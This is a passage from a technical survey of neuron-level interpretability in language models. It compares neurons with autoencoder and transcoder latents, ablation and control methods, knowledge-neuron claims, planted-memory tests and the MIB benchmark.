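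These neurons were coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer, so the objection to the earlier comparison doesn't apply, but the experiment has a different problem. To ablate a latent, Chen and colleagues set it to zero, rebuilt the activation vector from the remaining latents, and put the result into the model. This also deletes the error, which is the part of the vector that no latent describes. In the example with two neurons, removing the red latent from (1.0, 0.8) should leave the error of (0.1, −0.1), but this procedure leaves (0, 0). Some of the reported effect may therefore come from deleting the error. Running the model on a vector rebuilt from all the latents would show how much.

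The location of the units also favoured latents, because the residual stream carries the output of every earlier layer, while a neuron carries only its own contribution. For latents of the MLP activations, the fall in probability was about 77%, still well above the figure of about 45% for neurons. This difference is unsurprising, since a latent is a direction that can involve many neurons, and zeroing it changes many activations at once. Arora and colleagues instead studied how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, and that number can be similar for both kinds of unit even if single latents have larger effects.

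The two studies also examined different behaviours, and neurons may be a better unit for grammar than for facts. A model applies the rules of agreement in a large share of sentences but needs most facts only rarely. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, speculate that training assigns small groups of neurons to frequent computations with exact answers because this reduces interference from other functions. They have not tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

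### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski directly compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In 13 public transcoders, many latents had input and output directions that closely matched those of a single neuron. These latents were a minority in each transcoder but were much more active than the rest. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. They were rare in early layers.

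The copies also explained most of what the transcoders got right. In the layers examined, the transcoder's response to small changes in its input had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In an arithmetic test on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of latents that copied known addition neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

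Latents were still better at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the latent and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each one most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for latents and almost never for neurons. Yet the chosen neurons could distinguish texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly. Because a neuron can detect a concept very well and still respond most strongly to other text, there is reason to check what else activates it before naming it after a contrast.

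### Units for explanation

Latents are easier to describe than neurons, which helps when explaining a behaviour. Crowdworkers in Marks and colleagues' study rated latents as significantly more interpretable, although "neuron" again has its broad sense here. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but worse when the test included weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. The layer-19 neuron that appears three times in the agreement circuit has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive ones on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "can", so a single label would describe it poorly.

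Automatic descriptions can be wrong about a neuron's role even when the gradient score is clear. Arora and colleagues computed scores for 10,000 addition problems and found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its automatic description was about years ending in 7, in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. The description fits ordinary text but doesn't mention addition.

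A small group of neurons is sometimes a better unit than one neuron or one latent. Shilov and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, connected neurons that often scored highly together, and divided the resulting graph into groups. One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", ablating these six neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. The change was only 0.053 when the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that score among the top five in their layers on more than 20% of all prompts, and ablated the other 86,006 neurons in those six layers.

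With the rest of the six layers still ablated, removing any one neuron in this group barely changed the predictions, because the others compensated. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time might therefore discard all of them. But on new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

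Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces the models' capability. The approach also doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing model.

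### Units for editing

Existing editing experiments favour latents but are not conclusive. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. In a matched comparison, removing latents associated with gender raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. The equivalent edit to neurons raised accuracy to 80.6% and lowered the match with gender to 65.6%. Both edits changed activations while the model ran, and the neurons were again coordinates in the broad sense.

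Chen and colleagues edited the weights instead. They trained Gemma-2 models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, then tried to erase them. For neurons, they set all of a neuron's output weights to zero. For latents, they worked out which weights each latent's direction involved most and set those to zero. The approximate results were:

| Result after erasure | Latents | Neurons |
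|---|---|---|
| Private questions the model no longer answers | 80% | 65% |
| The same questions in other words | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions it still answers correctly | 70% | 20% |

The neuron edit did so much damage to unrelated knowledge that it was probably too broad, and deleting fewer neurons might have given a fairer comparison. The latent edit could also select individual weights, while the neuron edit always removed a whole column. Part of the latent edit's advantage may therefore come from making finer changes rather than from using latents to find them. Neurons have the practical benefit of corresponding to particular weights, whereas a latent exists only in the auxiliary network and has to be translated into a change to the model.

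### Units for tracking through training

A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so a researcher can compare its score across checkpoints. An autoencoder fits the activations of only one version of the model. Training another for each checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the new latents may differ from the old ones even if the model has hardly changed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the random starting values. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. In dictionaries of a million, only 22,000 had a match. If two checkpoints are compared using separately trained dictionaries, most of the apparent differences could therefore come from the transcoders. Using one dictionary for all checkpoints avoids this problem,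 but its error may grow as the model changes from the version it was trained on.

Neurons are therefore the more practical choice for following a model through training. But a neuron's function can change, since training can alter both what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. If a neuron's score for verb agreement falls, the neuron may have stopped distinguishing singular from plural, or later layers may have stopped using its output. Recording its activations on the same contrast pairs at each checkpoint helps distinguish these cases.

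## Selecting neurons and testing whether they are responsible

A gradient map gives every neuron a score, so researchers need a rule for choosing which to keep. Different rules can produce very different lists. Each list only predicts which neurons are responsible for the behaviour, and it takes several tests to show that they are.

### From scores to a list of neurons

The usual method is to average each neuron's score over all contrast pairs and keep the k neurons with the highest averages, as Arora and colleagues did. But an average can favour a neuron that rarely matters. A neuron that scores 50 on one pair in 100 and 0 on the others averages 0.5, which ranks it above a neuron that scores 0.4 on every pair. Li and Subramani require a neuron to be in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. This rule would drop the first neuron, however large its effect on the one pair.

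Averaging also lets positive and negative scores cancel, sometimes only because of how the researcher set up the pairs. Suppose the metric is always log P(are) − log P(is), but the original sentence is plural in half of the pairs and singular in the other half. A neuron that detects plural subjects and promotes "are" gets a positive score on the first half. Its activation difference changes sign on the second half, which makes the score negative and the average close to zero. Defining the metric as the correct verb's log probability minus the wrong verb's prevents this, because the gradient then changes sign too and the score stays positive.

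A neuron's real effects can also cancel in the average, for example when it raises the metric by 0.3 on some prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on others. Averaging the absolute scores would keep this neuron, but it would also keep neurons whose scores are mostly noise. It therefore helps to compute both the signed and absolute averages, and to look at individual pairs when the two averages differ substantially.

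The sign of a score also matters for neurons that consistently work against a behaviour. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all pairs and select only from neurons with a positive total, so their lists exclude these neurons. But in the subject-verb agreement experiments, about a dozen of the 100 top-ranked nodes for one sentence type had negative scores. Leaving such neurons out can produce a circuit that performs better than the model it is supposed to explain.

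A researcher can keep every neuron whose score is at least a certain share of the total, instead of keeping a fixed number of neurons. If six neurons score 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a cutoff of 5% keeps four of them. If ten neurons each score 1, the same cutoff keeps all ten, so the number kept depends on how concentrated the scores are. However, scores from different layers count the same signals more than once, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

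### Held-out examples

Testing neurons on the same pairs used to select them would be partly circular. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will get high averages by luck, and their effects will shrink on new pairs. Li and Subramani selected neurons using 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on another 200.

Testing on held-out pairs from the same template rules out luck, but any flaw in the template affects those pairs too, so it also helps to test on sentences with different nouns and a different structure.

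Another check is to repeat the selection on resampled data. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did this for neurons that an earlier study had linked to false answers. Instead of gradients, they used a sparse probe, which is a classifier that predicts whether an answer is false from the activations of very few neurons. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in at least one of the lists. Across resampled versions of three question sets, the average overlap was 0.45 to 0.69. For two lists of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six.

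The instability arises partly because 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected. A sparse probe can often use either of two such neurons with similar results. Gradient scores are less vulnerable to this problem because they also depend on how a neuron affects the output. If two neurons have identical activations but only one affects the answer, their gradient scores differ. If both have the same effect, they get the same score, but a little noise can still make a strict cutoff keep one and drop the other.

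### What to put in an ablated neuron's place

The next two tests are to ablate the selected neurons, which should remove the behaviour, and to ablate everything else, which should preserve it. The results of both tests depend on the value that replaces the original activation.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) distinguishes two ways that replacing a unit's activation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing supplies wrong information, for example by making the model treat a plural subject as singular or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the unit.

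Zero ablation can do great damage even when a neuron carries almost no information about the prompt, because later layers may rely on its usual level. Mean ablation avoids this but can also give misleading results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and later layers respond fully to anything above 0.5. Its mean activation is 1, so mean ablation makes later layers treat every prompt as one of the 10%. This is wrong for 90% of prompts, while a constant of 0 would be wrong for only 10%.

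Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage. With M for the intact model and L for the loss between two sets of predictions, the replacement for unit u is:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with u set to a, M)

Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing. Neither does the value inserted by resampling, which is the unit's activation on a randomly chosen prompt. Resampling's average damage is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from a*, the best single constant. Zero and mean ablation each insert a constant, so they can't do less damage than a* either. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

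Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John:

| Method | Replacement value | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's, median | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | Value on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with other names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
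| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | Value on the matching prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation did three times as much. Most of the damage from these two usual methods therefore came from spoofing. These components are much larger than neurons, so the ratios may not hold for neurons.

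Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each set of ablated units, because the best constants depend on what else the researcher removes. When most of the model is outside the circuit, the optimisation also tunes a very large number of constants. These can make the model more likely to predict a name, though they can't indicate which one, so the circuit may look more self-sufficient than it is.

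Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching that replaces a unit's activation with its value on the second example of a contrast pair. This makes it the natural test for a contrastive score, whereas mean or optimal ablation also tests what the unit contributes to both examples.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for comparing sets of neurons than for measuring the size of an effect. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean instead of zero ablation, and their conclusions did not change. For neuron circuits, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.86 when they chose neurons by integrated gradients and at 0.80 when they used RelP.

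### Random and activation-only controls

Removing any few thousand neurons may harm a model, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit, and define:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 81% without the random neurons and 36% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Neuron circuits had an average necessity of 0.49 with integrated gradients and 0.50 with RelP, across six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters.

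The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because some layers are more sensitive than others. Cavus and colleagues made this comparison for the nine neurons linked to false answers in Gemma 3 4B. The intact model answered 49.6% of trivia questions correctly. Suppressing the nine neurons reduced this to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers also reduced it, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. The reported significance test compares the nine neurons with the intact model, not with the random neurons, so it doesn't show that the remaining difference of one percentage point is more than chance.

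Readers of a forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, discussed a more basic weakness of random controls. The post compares prompts about Dallas and San Francisco in Gemma-2-2B, whose correct answers are Austin and Sacramento. It ranks neurons by the difference in their activations between the two prompts times the gradient, then adds the differences for the top-ranked neurons to their activations on the Dallas prompt. Changing one neuron in layer 19 raised Sacramento's logit by 5.7 and its probability from almost zero to 15.4%. In a larger set of runs, changing a small group of neurons switched the model to the other answer 75% of the time, while changing random neurons had much less effect.

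One reader objected that this was to be expected, because sorting neurons by gradient would produce a small set with a large effect even if the neurons were random. A calculation supports this. Suppose the effects of the model's 239,616 neurons were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The top 100 would have an average effect of about 3.6 standard deviations and a combined effect of about 360. The combined effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons would typically be about 10 in either direction. The selected neurons would therefore have about 36 times the effect of the control, although none of them had any special role.

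The author replied that the score uses the activation difference as well as the gradient, so it excludes influential neurons that don't respond to the change of city. This doesn't answer the objection, because sorting neurons by any accurate prediction of their effect will find large effects. The author also argued that the top-ranked neurons are easier to interpret because their activations peak more sharply, at an average of 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons. But ranking neurons partly by the size of their activation difference is likely to favour those with high peaks anyway.

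An activation-only control would help to show whether the gradient improves the selection. The researcher selects the same number of neurons by activation difference alone and runs the same tests. If these neurons have equally sharp peaks, the gradient has not helped to find interpretable neurons. If ablating them has as much effect, the gradient has not helped to find influential ones. A gradient-only control tests the contribution of the activation difference in the same way.

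The post also reports controls that reverse the changes, shuffle them among neurons or apply them at the wrong token. Each control weakened or reversed the effect, which shows that the scores correctly predicted the effect's direction and position. The controls don't show that the neurons play the same role on other prompts. The reader suggested making a specific claim about what one neuron does that would surprise other researchers. Such a claim is more informative because new prompts could show it to be false.

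### Effects on other tasks

A stronger control is to ablate neurons that are equally influential for a different task. If ablating the neurons for addition harms addition much more than ablating the neurons for a science quiz does, it can't be that ablating any high-scoring neurons would harm addition as much.

Li and Subramani measured this for addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences with the right name, reading colours from a passage, and two sets of science questions. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the circuits for the other five tasks. They also measured consistency, the share of an example's top 10% of units that belong to the circuit for the whole task:

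| Units | Scoring method | Consistency, median | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were very consistent but hardly specific. This is understandable, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and can serve many tasks at once. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six integrated-gradients circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific, which is good evidence against the objection that gradients find only generally influential neurons. But few neurons that scored highly on one example did so on most others.

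The large cutoff partly explains the low consistency. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% for one example contains about 24,000 neurons, and many of these may have scores so small that their rank is nearly arbitrary. The circuit for a whole task still had 2,242 neurons on average, whereas random lists would have almost no neurons that appeared in half of 1,000 examples. Each list could therefore contain a small, stable core and many other neurons that change from prompt to prompt. However, neurons were much less consistent than larger components at every cutoff, so the large cutoff can't be the only cause.

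A shared circuit can leave out important units, as in the names task, where ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Ablating latents in Gemma-2-2B gave the same result: the model still chose the right name every time after Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents shared by most examples. But when they ablated the top 10% of latents for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which reduces the probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that select the name differ between examples. Averaging over a dataset could therefore remove the units a researcher is looking for.

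Han and colleagues studied larger models and more tasks. They scored neurons at the last token of the prompt and made 46 lists, each containing the top 0.1% of a model's neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two lists as the percentage of all distinct neurons in the lists that appeared in both. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons at the first rate and 120 at the second. Random lists would share about two, so even very different tasks have a substantial number of neurons in common.

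The effects of ablating these neurons also varied by domain. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Some of the overlap within domains could come from vocabulary or format instead of reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues partly address this by applying the method to GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the finer divisions in the larger models. The result is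 weaker evidence about format, since a model that can't do a task may not use the format the same way.

### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues also used neurons to explain a single answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To produce "Austin", the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. Researchers had already found latents for these steps in a different model, and Arora and colleagues tested whether they could find a similar structure in ordinary neurons.

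The metric was the sum of the five highest logits, without a contrasting prompt or a wrong answer to subtract. The researchers scored the neurons with RelP, kept those that scored at least 0.5% of the metric, and excluded 12 that had high scores on every dataset. This left 257 neurons, whose scores must add up to at least 128% of the metric, so the 0.5% can't be a share of a fixed whole. Neurons that raise every token's logit equally also raise the metric, even though this doesn't change the probabilities.

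From the 257 neurons, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4:

| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Represents the word "capital" | Yes |
| State | 6 | Represents the word "state" | No |
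| Dallas | 2 | Represents the city | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Represents the state that contains it | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Promotes the names of capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Promotes the answer | Yes |

The changes fitted the proposed roles. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. General damage would be unlikely to change the state but leave the type of answer intact, so this result is more informative than a wrong answer alone.

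Picking neurons by hand weakens the evidence. The six groups match categories from the earlier study, so the researchers knew what they were looking for, and with 257 descriptions to search, they had many chances to find a match. Some of the matches are loose. The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and one of the "Say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, about 91% of the circuit, even though they also passed the cutoff.

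The choice of steering strength raises a similar problem, because the researchers selected one strength for each group from a wide range. Suppose a group with no special role had a 10% chance of producing a fitting answer at any one strength. In nine independent attempts, it would have a 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, chance of producing at least one. Neighbouring strengths usually have similar effects, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%. The direction of an effect can also depend on the strength. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, moderate increases in one neuron's activation favoured "Austin" over "the", while ablating the neuron or changing its activation by a large amount in either direction had the opposite effect.

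A fairer test would be to choose the steering strength on some questions and apply it to others, then repeat the search over the same range of strengths with random groups of the same size from the 257 neurons. Ablation would also test responsibility more directly than steering, since multiplying an activation by −4 takes it far outside its usual range. The "State" result is ambiguous because the model may not need these neurons, or other neurons may compensate for them.

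A follow-up experiment avoids most of these problems. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring "Say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, steered it on all 50 questions about state capitals in their dataset, and reported the results for every strength from 0 to twice the normal activation. In most cases, steering it could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is the best evidence in the case study that a particular neuron has a particular role.

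They also selected neurons more systematically than by hand. They labelled 10,000 addition problems by the last digit of the answer and measured how well each neuron's score separated one digit from the others. The measure was the probability that a random problem with the digit has a higher score than a random problem without it, so 0.5 is chance. For every digit, at least one neuron had a value of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The researcher must know in advance which property to label, but the selection doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the descriptions.

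### Knowledge neurons

A longer dispute concerns whether particular neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "knowledge neurons" and argued that a model stores a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, in two to five MLP neurons. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes their method and applies it to grammar.

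The method uses integrated gradients to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value. For each prompt, it keeps neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score. It then selects neurons that pass this cutoff on at least 70% of the prompts for the same fact, adjusting the 70% in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remain. Because the procedure partly determines this small number, the number alone is not evidence that the model stores facts in a few places.

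Interventions gave better evidence. When Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell, while the probabilities of other words stayed largely the same. They also changed some of the model's answers by altering these neurons' activations, without further training.

Niu and colleagues ran the same search on the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Their main experiments used BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They placed each of 283 such word pairs in 1,000 sentences. One neuron in layer 9 appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither neuron appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number.

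The plural neuron's effect extended beyond the words used to find it. Setting it to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, and it made most singular words more likely. But it also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't grammatically require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

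These shifts in probability rarely changed the model's choice. In the experiment with "these" and "those", the model gave the grammatical word the higher probability in 100% of sentences before the edit and 94.8% after it. This was the largest drop among the grammar tests reported for BERT. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons for facts and grammar were also in the same upper layers.

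Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, a method that edits MLP weights instead of activations. It was much better at producing the intended answer, but the change did not extend to closely related statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", which influence the words a model produces in certain contexts, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

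The search also finds grammar neurons, but this is not a strong argument against knowledge neurons. A gradient score finds whatever affects the metric, so a search with grammatical prompts should find neurons that affect grammar. It does show that finding a neuron with this search can't prove that the neuron stores a fact. Edits also fail to carry over to equivalent statements, which is a more serious problem because a model that had stored a new fact should be able to use it in other wordings.

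The weak effect of zeroing a few neurons is harder to interpret, because the neurons may contribute little, or others may take over when they are missing, as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 do. Researchers also don't know where an ordinary fact is stored, so they can't check how many responsible neurons a search has missed. They can do this check with memories they plant in known weights.

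## Comparing methods on planted memories and shared benchmarks

Researchers can plant a memory in chosen neurons and count how many of those neurons each method finds. This is a stronger test than ablation alone, because it shows which neurons a method missed and doesn't depend on whether other neurons compensate for the ablated ones.

### Writing a text into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The sentences define things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as "Gamma variant, also known as lineage P.1". For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and fine-tuned only the output weights of those neurons. They stopped when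 the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, an average probability of about 0.95 per token.

Every method then had to name a fixed share of the neurons in each layer. Its recall is the percentage of the planted neurons that it named. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- Activations ranks neurons by how active they are.
- Integrated gradients follows each neuron from zero to its actual activation, as in the work on knowledge neurons.
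- Zero-Out ablates one neuron at a time and measures the effect on the loss.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn a mask that multiplies each neuron's activation. Training keeps the loss on the text low while pushing as many mask values as possible towards zero.

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two learned masks, Slimming and Hard Concrete, were clearly the best. When the memory was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and each list contained 0.5% of them, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, while a random list would find 0.5%. Integrated gradients and Zero-Out had similar recall and usually beat Activations, although Activations did better than integrated gradients in both Pythia models when the memory occupied only 0.1% of the neurons. Slimming was significantly better than integrated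 gradients in all 24 combinations of model, planted share and list length, and Hard Concrete was significantly better in 23.

A list can have high recall but low precision. A list of 0.5% of the neurons is five times as long as a planted set of 0.1%, so even with a recall of 80%, only 16% of the neurons on the list are planted. Some of the others may affect the loss, because predicting the sentence also depends on ordinary grammar and vocabulary, but the test counts them as errors. A contrast with a similar sentence that the model hasn't memorised would remove some of them, but the methods in this comparison used only the planted text.

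### Deleting memorised texts

A memory from fine-tuning may be stored differently from one that a model picks up during its original training. Chang and colleagues therefore also collected texts that the models had already memorised, such as mailing addresses, poems and Bible verses. They set the neurons on each method's list to zero and measured how much the share of correctly predicted tokens fell, both for the target text and for the other memorised texts. These are the falls in percentage points after ablating 0.5% of the neurons, with the target text first and the other texts second:

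| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Integrated gradients did the least damage to other texts, but it also erased less of the target. Comparing the methods at similar levels of erasure is fairer. In Pythia-6.9B, when Hard Concrete was used to ablate only 0.1% of the neurons, the target lost 29.2 points and the other texts lost 3.8. Integrated gradients needed 0.5% of the neurons for a similar drop of 32.3 points on the target, and the other texts lost 4.9. The result was similar in GPT2-XL. In Pythia-2.8B, however, integrated gradients was more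 precise. For about the same erasure, the other texts lost 2.1 points with integrated gradients and 3.7 with Hard Concrete.

Zero-Out did poorly even though it measures each neuron's effect exactly. If errors in the gradient were the main problem, it should have performed best. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of ablating neurons one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of ablating many together. The masks probably did better because training them identifies which neurons matter in combination.

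Ablating the neurons for one address also harmed other addresses, and ablating those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible harmed the others in that group. Hard Concrete may have failed to separate these texts, or the model may use the same neurons for several related ones. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. The memories were also spread over many layers. When the researchers ablated the same number of neurons in a single layer, they erased much less of the target, except in layer 1, where ablation also badly harmed the other texts.

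The methods rank in the same overall order on both tests, with the masks first, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, then Activations. This agreement covers only how well the methods find or erase the target, because the planted test doesn't measure damage to other memories. Chang and colleagues repeated the planted test with sentences from 2022 and 2023 and with different random neurons, and reached the same conclusions. But they presented this work in June 2024, before RelP existed, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

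### Fixing the location during training

Researchers can also choose the neurons before a model learns anything. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the gradients during training, depending on the text. If a is a neuron's activation and μ is the mask value for the current text, the network passes on:

a′ = μa + (1 − μ) stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. Since a′ always equals a, the forward pass is unchanged, but the gradient that flows back through the neuron is multiplied by μ. With μ = 0, no gradient from the text flows back through the neuron to the weights that produced its activation.

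In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient to all but one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with this coordinate, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top, an effect they call absorption because they had blocked gradients only for "California". In another experiment, they added MLP neurons to a small model trained on children's stories and routed the gradients from selected words in stories about forests and trees to these neurons. They then deleted the neurons to remove what the model had learned from those stories.

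Cloud and colleagues use the method to remove and control abilities, not to grade attribution methods. It could provide a more realistic test than planting a sentence after training, because the memory would form alongside everything else the model learns. But the correct set of neurons would be less certain. Absorption can bring related knowledge into the chosen neurons, and the other neurons still take part in the forward pass, so some may also contribute to the memory.

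### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when every study uses its own tasks and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a shared benchmark. Its tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each example comes with a fixed contrasting prompt, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

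The main track ranks attention heads, whole MLP blocks or the connections between them. It keeps the highest-ranked share k of the model, patches everything else with activations from the contrasting prompt, and computes the faithfulness f(k). Repeating this for ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100%, gives a curve, which two measures summarise:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task well. CMD is more suitable for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

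The area depends mostly on large circuits. Suppose method A reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the model and stays there, while method B has a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% and 1 from 10% onwards. Their CPR scores are about 1.00 and 0.93, although A's circuit is a hundred times smaller. CPR can also exceed 1 when circuits leave out units that work against the right answer, which CMD counts as an error. Edin and colleagues point out that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding strong opposing units, because including them in small circuits lowers faithfulness.

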